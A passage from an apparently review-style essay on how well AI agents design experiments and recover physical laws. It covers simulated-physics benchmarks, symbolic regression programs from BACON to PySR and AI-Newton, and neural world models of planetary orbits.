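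A convincing trial would take a set of comparable problems, such as enzymes whose behaviour nobody has yet described, and give each to several planners with the same equipment and budget. Random choice is too weak to be the only comparison, because scientists don't choose experiments at random. Experienced chemists should plan some of the searches, and others should follow a simple rule that spreads measurements evenly over the range. Each planner would then predict the results of new interventions, which a different laboratory would measure. The main result would be the number of experiments, including failed runs, that each planner needed to reach a given accuracy.

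The trial should also record how long each method takes, because MDA chooses one experiment at a time. Suppose MDA needs 20 experiments and random choice needs 60, each experiment takes a week, and the laboratory can run 20 at once. MDA would take 20 weeks and random choice would take three. A planner for such a laboratory would have to choose experiments in batches, and would save fewer experiments as a result.

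The number of problems also affects how precisely the benefit can be estimated. With twelve simulated reactions and three runs of each, Murphy's estimate of the benefit ranged from a 1.4-fold to an eightfold reduction in error. Testing three planners on twelve real reactions, with 15 measurements per planner for each reaction, would take 540 measurements per run, which is feasible for quick enzyme tests. A planner like MDA chooses 12 experiments one after another, which would take three years if each were a three-month study in mice.

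## How well AI agents plan experiments in simulated worlds

Researchers mostly use simulators to test how well AI agents plan experiments, because trials in real laboratories are slow. A simulated experiment takes seconds, and the researchers know the right answer. They usually invent the laws of the simulated world, because a model asked to discover gravity could recall Newton's formula instead.

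Models can recall many less famous laws too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave 14 language models 118 problems from six sciences, telling them only what the inputs and outputs were. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, giving the best published formula for 44 percent of the problems without seeing any data. Testing models on invented laws removes most of the advantage of recall, though a model that knows many laws can still try variations on them until one fits.

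### DiscoverPhysics

DiscoverPhysics, which Wiemann and colleagues released in May 2026, contains 22 worlds in which particles move under unfamiliar forces. In one world, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In others, the force fades unusually fast with distance, changes over time or comes with a steady drift in one direction. Half of the worlds are private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

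An agent investigates a world in rounds:

1. The agent receives some sample trajectories and a warning that the laws of physics may differ from real ones. It gets no information about the force or about hidden particles.
2. It chooses where to release test particles and how fast they move, in some worlds also their charges or masses, and the times at which to measure them.
3. The simulator returns the measurements with about 5 percent random noise.
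4. The agent can propose a law and have ordinary software fit the constants to the data.
5. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

An agent has to pass on both prediction and explanation. The program's mean squared error on new particles must be less than a tenth of the variance of their true paths. The explanation must score at least nine points out of ten from Claude Opus 4.6, which grades it against criteria that experts wrote.

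Eleven models attempted each world five times. The table shows five of them, with scores from May 2026.

| Model | Worlds passed on one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score (out of 1) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
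| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Four of the other six models never passed a world. GPT-5.5 passed more than 20 times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, so these scores are probably already out of date. There seem to be no published scores on all 22 worlds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The 50 percent figure counts a world as solved if any of the five attempts passed. A laboratory studying something unknown would have no known answer to check the five explanations against, so it would have to work out which one was right. Huang and colleagues found that models are poor at this and often submit a worse law than the best one they have considered. The 26.4 percent figure is therefore closer to what a scientist could expect from a single investigation.

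GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with about a fifth of Opus 4.7's error, but Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants instead of rethinking the law. But the results are only weak evidence that Opus 4.7 explains better. The two models' average explanation scores differ by less than their margins of error, and in single attempts Opus 4.7 passed about 29 times out of 110, compared with about 24 for GPT-5.5.

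Wiemann and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from choosing their own experiments, by having the simulator release the test particles from random positions while the agents analysed the results as usual. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they had chosen, and for Opus 4.7 the benefit grew with more rounds. The open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

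Which model did better also depended on how many rounds of experiments were allowed. With two, four or eight rounds, GPT-5.5 was ahead on both prediction and explanation. Its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round, while Opus 4.7's kept improving and overtook them at 16 rounds. If each round took three months, a laboratory with one year could run four rounds and would have done better with GPT-5.5.

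### A force that changes direction

In the world called oscillator, a fixed particle alternately attracts and repels a moving one. The moving particle accelerates away from the fixed one at a rate of

a = −0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r

where r is the distance between the particles, t is the time, and p₁ and p₂ are properties that the agent sets. The negative sign means that the force starts as a pull. It has vanished by t = 1, is a push of the same strength at t = 2, and is back to the original pull at t = 4.

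Wiemann and colleagues describe two attempts by Opus 4.7 that differed only in the random seed. In the successful attempt, the agent released particles in various places and noticed that their velocities swung back and forth. It measured over much longer times in the second round, concluded in the third that the force depends on time, and submitted the right law after the fourth.

In the failed attempt, the agent looked at how particles moved just after release and guessed that the force was a steady pull proportional to 1/r. It then measured over very short times. When a software error stopped it from fitting the law's constants, it responded by measuring over even shorter times. It submitted the steady pull as its answer after five rounds, leaving 11 unused.

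At t = 0.1 the true force is about 1 percent weaker than at the start, which is well within the noise. An agent trying to distinguish a steady force from an oscillating one can expect to learn almost nothing from measurements this early. If the agent had released a particle from rest, well away from the fixed particle, and measured its velocity at t = 3, it would have found the particle moving outwards, which a steady pull could not explain. The agent had no reason to measure so late, because it was considering only steady forces.

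### Hidden particles and other failures

Both leading models failed on every attempt in four of the eleven public worlds. One of these worlds contains 30 fixed particles of three kinds that look the same. One kind pulls with a strength of 1, another pulls with a strength of 3, and the third pushes with a strength of 2. In all ten attempts, the agents submitted a law in which every particle has the same strength.

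Suppose there are ten particles of each kind. Their total pull is then

10 × 1 + 10 × 3 − 10 × 2 = 20

Thirty identical particles with a strength of 2/3 each would have the same total, so from far away the two worlds look almost alike. Releasing a test particle next to a single fixed one would have revealed the difference, but the agents never tried this.

Another of these worlds has 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones. None of the agents suggested that something unseen might be present. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic close encounters. In 1846, Le Verrier treated a far smaller discrepancy in the motion of Uranus as a sign of an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune.

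In the public worlds, 50 attempts failed because their predictions were not accurate enough. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the record of each attempt and assign the failure to one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Chose experiments that could not separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Made numerical errors when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
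| Wrote a program that did not match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting software | 2 | 2 |

Of the 50 failures, 12 came from poor planning, meaning that the agent chose the wrong experiments or stopped at the wrong time. Another 15 came from programming and numerical errors. In one world, for example, GPT-5.5 found the correct force in four of five attempts but failed because its program mishandled a head-on collision. In 15 more failures, the agent never came up with the right kind of law, which fits Murphy's finding that proposing better formulas helped more than choosing better experiments. These counts are rough because many attempts went wrong in several ways and a model classified its own mistakes.

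### Easier and harder tests

NewtonBench, from October 2025, gives the agent more help. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the agent knows from the start which variables matter, so it does not have to suspect a hidden particle. According to Murphy, the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and each hides a modified version of a familiar law, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and has to recover the formula. Even knowing the variables, the best models at the time solved only about 30 percent of the complex tasks, and a small amount of noise halved their scores.

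Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in September 2026. The agent starts without data and queries a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with a changed structure, such as an added term. An agent scores 50 out of 100 for recovering only the published part and 100 for recovering the whole law. GPT-6 averaged 72.5, compared with 58.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.3 for GPT-5.5. Because a model can get the first 50 points partly from memory, GPT-6's lead in discovering something new is larger than it looks from the raw scores.

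*MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that, like an astronomer, can observe a system but not change it. The agent decides what to measure, when, and how precisely within a fixed budget, and more precise measurements use more of the budget. It then predicts the system's future state under altered laws of mechanics, fluid flow or quantum physics.

Jain and colleagues tested four Gemini models, of which Gemini 3 Flash was the newest. In the mechanics test, they divided each agent's error in predicting positions by the diagonal of the box containing the objects. The lowest error, 0.29, came from the version with normal physics. If the objects were equally likely to be anywhere in the box, an agent that always guessed the centre would also have an error of about 0.29. The agents therefore seem to have gained little from their measurements.

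Instructions based on Bayesian experimental design reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in most versions of the mechanics test but did not consistently help Gemini 3 Flash. In another test, Jain and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro the form of the altered law and asked it to estimate only the strength of the alteration. Its estimates were consistently too low, as if biased towards familiar physics.

In all of these tests, the agent is told that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint as well. They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, allowed each up to 100 turns and asked them only to explore freely and report what they learned. Agents could push and throw objects and build their own tools. There were 15 rooms, and 14 of them had one altered law. A discovery counted only if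 the agent stated the law correctly and supported everything in its report with experiments.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 percent of attempts, and the other 11 models made none. One of Astra's successes shows good experimental planning. When a red ball hit a blue one, both changed colour, and a second collision changed them back. The balls could have been swapping colours, or each flipping between red and blue. Astra made two red balls collide, because swapping would leave both red and flipping would turn both blue. Both stayed red, so the balls were swapping colours.

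The gap between Astra and the other models is less clear than these scores suggest. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7 percent of attempts, close to Astra's 19 percent, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. GPT-6.1-Sol, another OpenAI model, judged the evidence, and no person reviewed its decisions. Opus 5 may have guessed well without testing its guesses, or the judge may have been stricter with reports written in a different style.

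Yang and colleagues also tested Astra under different conditions. Telling it that the laws might be altered and giving it a clue raised its discovery rate from 16.7 to 28.6 percent, so noticing that something is odd is only part of the difficulty. Preventing it from building tools lowered the rate to 4.8 percent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions still open.

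Models also reported laws that did not exist. In the one room with normal physics, the judge rejected 36 percent of the reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek's model inferred that a grey floor tile was slippery because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving when the agent pushed it.

### Agents that ignore evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García and colleagues studied how agents reason in eight scientific fields. Wiemann and colleagues report that the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records and changed their minds because of a refutation in only 26 percent, even when they reached correct answers. An agent that works this way can succeed when its first guess is good, but it is unlikely to correct a bad one. Comparable figures for people would make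 these more informative, since even Newton sometimes dismissed contrary evidence.

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. In about a quarter of its failures on NewtonBench and on the enzyme reactions that Murphy used, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues built a system that makes an agent record which results support or contradict each hypothesis and review that record before submitting an answer. The system raised accuracy by up to a fifth on both sets of problems compared with the best alternative method.

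*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Like Murphy's agent, its agent keeps several rival models and tests them where their predictions differ most. It records each model's predictions before running the experiment. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the model and discards any revision that contradicts earlier results. In September 2026, this method raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt pass rate on DiscoverPhysics from 7.3 to 56.4 percent.

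The starting 7.3 percent is far below the 21.7 percent that Wiemann and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Judging by the percentages, Zhao and colleagues also seem to have used only the 11 public worlds, whose laws and marking criteria anyone can read. Even with five attempts, their agent passed only 63.6 percent, which would be seven of 11. The four unsolved worlds may be the same four that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed every time.

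In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from earlier experiments. After each batch of attempts, a language model writes short notes on what worked and what went wrong, and the agent reads them before its next attempt. The team tested this mainly on physics puzzles in which the agent drops a ball to set off a chain of events.

In one puzzle, an agent had to use a catapult to throw a ball to a target at position 3.50. It started from the drop height recommended in its notes, −0.5, and the ball landed at 4.78. Raising the height to 0 sent the ball backwards to −0.92. According to its notes, the response in such cases is chaotic and small steps tend to jump past the target, so the agent tried the midpoint, −0.25. The ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough.

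On the two hardest puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none unaided, 11 and 20 percent when it could experiment, and 83 and 96 percent when it also had notes. Chandra and colleagues first published the method in June 2026 and later added results for GPT-6 Astra. With the method, its solve rate rose from 6 to 100 percent on one puzzle and from 0 to 76 percent on the other.

Using the notes without new experiments, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 percent of the two puzzles on average, or 45 percent when it reasoned for longer. With experiments, it solved 91 percent. In these puzzles, extra reasoning replaced some of the experiments but far from all of them, even though the agent had notes from many similar cases.

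Chandra and colleagues also tested the method on two DiscoverPhysics worlds, using Claude Sonnet 5. The model's average explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in the other. But the notes came from earlier attempts at the same world, so they may have contained much of the answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would plan in a world it had never seen.

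### What a comparison with scientists would need

The worlds in DiscoverPhysics are much simpler than a laboratory. The public worlds have at most about 35 particles, the noise is mild and random, and the instruments never drift or break. In a two-particle world, the quality of explanations fell sharply when the noise rose above 20 percent, but Opus 4.7 still explained a 26-particle world well at 50 percent noise.

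The language model that grades explanations can also make mistakes. Wiemann and colleagues print one sample result from each public world, and only one of these combines accurate predictions with a poor explanation score. In that world, Qwen3.5 proposed a pull that weakens with the square of the distance, with a fitted constant of 0.17. The judge gave it half marks, partly because it mistook this for ordinary gravity in two dimensions, which weakens in proportion to distance, not its square. The researchers had used an unusual law, a fractional Laplacian, one version of which gives exactly an inverse-square pull with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Qwen3.5 may therefore have found the right force and lost marks for not naming the mathematics behind it.

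Wiemann and colleagues did not test any physicists, so nobody knows whether passing a quarter of the worlds on one attempt is poor or impressive. A useful comparison would give experimental physicists the same private worlds and the same 16 rounds, with a programmer to write their code. It would also need more worlds. If each group solved about half the worlds, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 30 percentage points with 22 worlds and about 10 with 200.

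The organisers could then test planning separately from analysis by having physicists and agents analyse each other's data as well as their own side's. Each would try to explain a world they had not seen, sometimes from measurements chosen by a physicist and sometimes from measurements chosen by an agent. Agents would plan as well as physicists if both groups solved about as many worlds from the agents' measurements as from the physicists', including worlds with hidden particles and faulty instruments.

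## Whether patterns found in data become general laws

Good experiments help scientists generalise only if someone can find the law behind the results. Programs have searched data for laws since the 1970s, mainly by symbolic regression, which looks for the formula itself instead of only adjusting the constants in a formula chosen beforehand. A formula found this way may still fail in new cases.

### How a program searches for a formula

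The program starts with the measured quantities, constants, and operations such as multiplication and square root. It combines them into candidate formulas, fits the constants to the data, and scores each candidate. It then alters or combines the best ones and repeats the process, often millions of times.

The score has to reward short formulas as well as accurate ones, because a long enough formula can fit any set of measurements, errors included. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, describe the rule used by PySR, a free program for symbolic regression. It compares each formula with the next shorter candidate and divides the gain in accuracy by the added length. One way to write this is

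score = ln(old error ÷ new error) / (number of symbols added)

The table applies this rule to the six planets Kepler knew. T is the planet's period in years, and a is its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance.

| Formula | Symbols | Typical error in ln T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 0.61 | – |
| T = a × a | 3 | 0.61 | 0 |
| T = a × √a | 4 | 0.0005 | about 7 |
| T = 1.0001 × a × √a | 6 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |

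The third formula, Kepler's third law, easily scores highest. The fourth is two symbols longer and hardly more accurate.

Short formulas are also less likely to fit by luck, because there are fewer of them. Suppose a program tries 100 million wrong formulas, each with a one in ten chance of matching any given measurement. With eight measurements, about one wrong formula would match them all. With 12, the chance of any wrong formula matching them all is about one in 10,000. Trying fewer formulas and using more measurements both protect against coincidence, but a formula that fits every planet may still fail for comets.

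The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length. Ten possible symbols can form 10¹³ strings of 13 symbols. A computer testing a million strings a second would need almost four months to test them all, and each extra symbol would multiply the time by ten.

Units rule out most candidates without a test. Suppose a force F depends on two masses, the distance r between them and a constant G measured in m³/(kg·s²). Nobody can add kilograms to metres, so the program can skip any formula containing m₁ + r. The formulas that have the units of force all take the form

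F = (G m₁² / r²) × f(m₁/m₂)

The program now has to find a function of one ratio instead of four quantities. In Newton's law, the function f is m₂/m₁. But this simplification depends on including G, and physicists know the units of G only because they have Newton's law. Without G, no combination of masses and distance has the units of force, so the program could infer from the units only that a quantity was missing.

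Symmetries shorten the search too. If shifting two bodies by the same amount in the same direction doesn't change the force between them, the program can replace their six coordinates with three differences. If the strength of the force is also the same in every direction, the distance between the bodies is enough.

### From BACON to language models

Pat Langley's 1977 program BACON follows a few simple rules. When two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. When one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. When a result stays constant, it reports a law. Planets farther from the Sun have longer orbital periods, so BACON divides distance (a) by period (T). The ratio a/T falls as a rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets a²/T, which rises as a/T falls. Multiplying a/T by a²/T gives a³/T², which is the same for every planet.

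BACON needed only three steps to reach Kepler's third law because a person had given it a table of the planets' distances from the Sun. Astronomers had to work out those distances from the planets' directions in the sky.

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used symbolic regression on motion-tracking data from real pendulums and oscillators to look for quantities that stay constant, such as energy. Many formulas stay constant for trivial reasons. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 however a pendulum moves. Schmidt and Lipson therefore accepted only formulas that also predicted how the measured quantities change in relation to one another.

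Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark automated the use of units and symmetries to find formulas in AI Feynman (2020). Their program trains a neural network to fit the data, then checks the network for symmetries, for instance by adding the same amount to two inputs and seeing whether the output changes. AI Feynman recovered all 100 formulas in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. However, Udrescu and Tegmark had generated the data from those formulas, so there was always a short formula to find.

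*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applied AI Feynman to the orbit of Mars. One of the resulting formulas, with rounded constants, is

r = 1 / (0.664 + 0.056 cos λ + 0.027 sin λ)^1.0007

where r is the planet's distance from the Sun and λ is its direction. If the exponent were exactly 1, this would be an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The constants imply an eccentricity, or degree of elongation, of 0.093, which matches the real orbit.

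Newer methods differ mainly in how they generate candidate formulas. Jain and colleagues list evolutionary searches like PySR's, programs that learn by trial and error to write good formulas, and language models that propose formulas based on their training in a field. Murphy's agent uses a language model. This can avoid most of the search, but the model may be repeating an answer from its training data.

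Parshin Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SRBench in 2025 to make it harder for models to succeed by recalling known formulas. Some of its 239 problems are known formulas rearranged into unfamiliar forms, and the others combine familiar terms with invented ones. The best system at the time recovered the right formula for 31.5 percent of the problems. Huang and colleagues' tests with altered laws suggest that language models have improved a great deal since, so this score is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

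### Two experiments on planetary motion

In all these tests, people chose which quantities to measure and often what kind of law to look for. Two experiments on planetary motion suggest how much these choices matter.

Lemos and colleagues wanted to recover the law of gravity from the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies in total). They used 30 years of half-hourly positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons service and kept three more years for testing.

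1. They built a network that calculates a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. The two bodies in a pair always feel equal and opposite forces, which is Newton's third law.
2. The network adds up the forces on each body and divides by a number specific to that body. This is Newton's second law, with the number playing the role of mass.
3. Training adjusts the force calculation and the masses until the predicted accelerations match the data.
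4. PySR then searches for a formula that reproduces the network's forces.

PySR tested more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. A short formula has too few parts to copy all of a network's small errors.

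Lemos and colleagues describe the data as real observations, but Horizons calculates positions using a theory of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations. The data were therefore much smoother than Brahe's, and the calculations that produced them already included the law.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave their model far less help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The model received a sequence of positions and learned to predict the next one. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

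Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model could use Newton's law for a related task. A physicist who knows the law and sees a few values of the force on a planet can work out the others. They gave the model the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, trained it further on these values, and asked it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of systems and used PySR to look for the law behind its answers. In five samples, PySR returned five different formulas, all wrong.

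| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Our solar system, 31 bodies | Ten million simulated systems |
| What the network learned to predict | Accelerations | The next position |
| Built-in assumptions | Forces between pairs, equal and opposite; one mass per body; acceleration = force ÷ mass | Almost none about physics |
| Formula from PySR | Newton's law | A different wrong formula for each sample |

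Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation may be that the five formulas are noise, since PySR always returns its best candidate, even when there is no pattern to find. Three of the formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), don't contain the distance and can never vary by more than a factor of two.

Part of the task was also impossible, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could infer the mass, or therefore the force, from positions alone. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem, and their estimates were worst for bodies that barely pull on anything else. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model two force values from each test system, enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which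 can be inferred from the two orbits together. PySR returned another wrong law, m₁/eʳ, from that model's answers. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led PySR to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a learner with the right quantities.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why good predictions did not help. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict moves, and the models' top choices were legal more than 99 percent of the time. When a model had to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the board it produced allowed the same next moves as the real one. Training on next moves does little to make a model distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a model can predict a planet's next position by continuing its ellipse, without calculating a force.

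General-purpose language models did little better. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten force values, without saying they were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other points were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise where it applied. These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

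### What the built-in assumptions account for

Lemos and colleagues built a network that had to learn only one unknown function, the force between two bodies, and one unknown number per body. Newton also had to come up with the parts that were built into the network, including the idea that acceleration equals force divided by mass. Their program therefore automated the last step of his discovery. They acknowledge this, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without making some assumptions.

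The two experiments also differed in their data and in what the networks learned to predict, so they can't show which assumptions mattered. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by changing one thing at a time.

They first blamed the way Vafa and colleagues represented positions. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing indicated that symbol 3,500 lies next to symbol 3,501. Even after training, the model's internal codes for the symbols gave only a rough map of space, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The model therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

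Liu and colleagues gave their own network plain numbers instead, and added noise to its training data to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, they encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the shape. The first network, which they call Keplerian, made better forecasts than the second, which they call Newtonian.

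It's less surprising than it sounds that a network limited to two positions encodes the force. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network can't predict the next position accurately without computing something equivalent to the acceleration, which for a planet is the force divided by a constant.

This network had also learned much less than Newton's law, which covers any two masses. Liu and colleagues put a star of the same mass at the centre of every system, so the network learned only how strongly a star of that mass pulls at each distance. It could not have told a heavy star from a light one, because two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network given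 only two positions would have failed on them.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the separate symbols and added physics in other ways. In one version, they also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit. This cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, although the results without this addition varied widely between training runs.

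More accurate forecasts did not always follow the laws of physics more closely. Of the six versions compared on ordinary orbits, the most accurate used the relative positions and motions of pairs of bodies, but its forecasts conserved angular momentum less well than those of a simpler version with three times the squared error.

Christou and colleagues also repeated a version of the force test, with 25 force values per orbit. They scored the directions of the predicted forces by the cosine of the error, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal values should change over time, averaged 0.54. That is equivalent to an error of 57 degrees, so even the best version's predicted forces pointed well away from the star. These results come from a single training run of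 each network.

Built-in assumptions help, but so far the network has recovered the full law only when people supplied most of the theory around it. For a phenomenon nobody understands, scientists would have to guess which assumptions to build in.

### Programs that form their own concepts

Lemos and colleagues gave each body an adjustable number that could serve as its mass. A program working in a new field would have to invent such concepts itself. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for simple mechanics.

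AI-Newton receives simulated data from 46 experiments with balls, springs and slopes. At the start it can use only positions, times and the layout of each experiment. It works through the experiments in a series of trials:

1. It picks an experiment and a few of the concepts it already has.
2. It searches for formulas that hold in that experiment.
3. If a law from other experiments fails here, it tries to repair the law by adding a simple term.
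4. It turns quantities that stay constant into new concepts and adds them to its store.

AI-Newton defined mass by hanging a ball from a spring and measuring how far the spring stretched. In some runs, it also defined mass by how quickly a ball on a spring oscillated. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The program found that the two always agree and kept only one.

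AI-Newton reached the conservation of energy by extending a narrower law. When balls bounce off one another, their total kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays the same. That total changes when a spring is attached, so AI-Newton added a term for the energy stored in the spring, and later terms for gravity. In up to 1,200 trials, it found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

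Concepts make general laws much shorter. For a ball on a slope attached to a spring, the full equation of motion contains the angles of the slope, the length of the spring and several products of these. A direct search would have to find the whole equation at once, but AI-Newton can derive it from a general law with three terms: mass times acceleration, the spring's force and gravity.

Fang and colleagues gave their program useful hints, although they say it has no prior physical knowledge. Its language includes rates of change and permanent properties of objects, which are close to the concepts of velocity and mass. They also chose 46 experiments that Newtonian mechanics explains completely. The program still found the main laws with some experiments removed at random, so it didn't depend on any single one. A harder test would include experiments that need a concept its language can't express.

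### Repeating a historical discovery

Language models learn scientists' concepts from their training text, but that text also contains the answers to famous problems. One proposal is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and test whether it can make that discovery.

Such a test is hard to run fairly. Old books often survive in later editions, with notes that give away the answer. There is also far less text from before 1900 than modern models train on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. To check for this, the testers could first give it problems that scientists of the time had already solved. They would also have to limit how many theories it could submit, so that it couldn't succeed by listing thousands. They would need to avoid hints too, because even asking about the orbit of Mercury in 1900 would reveal which of many unexplained observations mattered.

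Disguising the data is an easier way to keep a model from recalling the answer. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a star and a planet from a second planet, much like Brahe's record of the Sun and Mars, then removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a simple geometrical explanation.

After 67 minutes, the model had gone through many patterns without reaching ellipses. One was the sum of two circular motions, which is equivalent to two planets moving in circles around a star, as Copernicus proposed. When Panchekha gave it the answer, the model checked it for another 41 minutes and reported that the data supported it.

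This was a single informal run, and the disguise made the problem harder than Kepler's in one respect, because the model had to work out that the numbers were angles on a sphere. Kepler already knew he was looking at directions in the sky. Panchekha acknowledges that the disguise may have made the task too hard. The data were otherwise much better than Brahe's, with about 15,000 observations rounded to a thousandth of a degree.

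### Does anyone need to be able to read the law?

Lemos and colleagues prefer a formula to a neural network because scientists can interpret it and connect it to other theories. They also think it generalises better, because a correct formula should work at any scale, while a network is accurate only for inputs like those it trained on. Liu and colleagues agree that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient", and suspect that only a model of the mechanism can handle cases far outside its training data. They call this speculation and did not test their two networks on such cases.

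Other researchers judge a model by what it predicts. Jain and colleagues score agents on predictions because several formulas may fit a small set of measurements equally well. A network would have passed Vafa and colleagues' test by applying Newton's law to new tasks, even if nobody could read the law in its internal values. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

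A readable law is not necessarily general. Lemos and colleagues write that their formula could model the motion of galaxies, but stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than Newton's law predicts from the matter astronomers can see. Most astronomers explain this by adding unseen matter, and a few by changing the law. No one could have chosen between these explanations from the formula alone.

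A formula makes it easier to see what a model assumes. Newton's law contains the mass of the star, so anyone can calculate what happens if the mass doubles. If the network with two positions had been written as a formula, a reader would have noticed at once that there was no way to enter a different mass. Researchers can search a network's internal values for a quantity such as force, but they have to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues admit.

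Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that a model of any size trained on passive records learns only correlations, not the effects of interventions. He notes the opposing view that abstract reasoning emerges when a model is large enough and its data varied enough. The planetary networks fit his argument, since none of them could intervene. His argument applies less to agents like those tested in DiscoverPhysics, which choose their own experiments.

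A direct test would train a network and derive a formula from the same data, then compare their predictions under conditions absent from that data. For example, the data could cover single planets orbiting single stars, and the test cases might include comets that pass only once, pairs of stars, and a star that suddenly loses half its mass. Networks already become less accurate under milder changes. In a version of Christou and colleagues' network that predicts positions relative to the star, the squared error was about eight times as large on very elongated orbits as on ordinary ones, even though the training data included elongated orbits and the forecasts for them were half as long.

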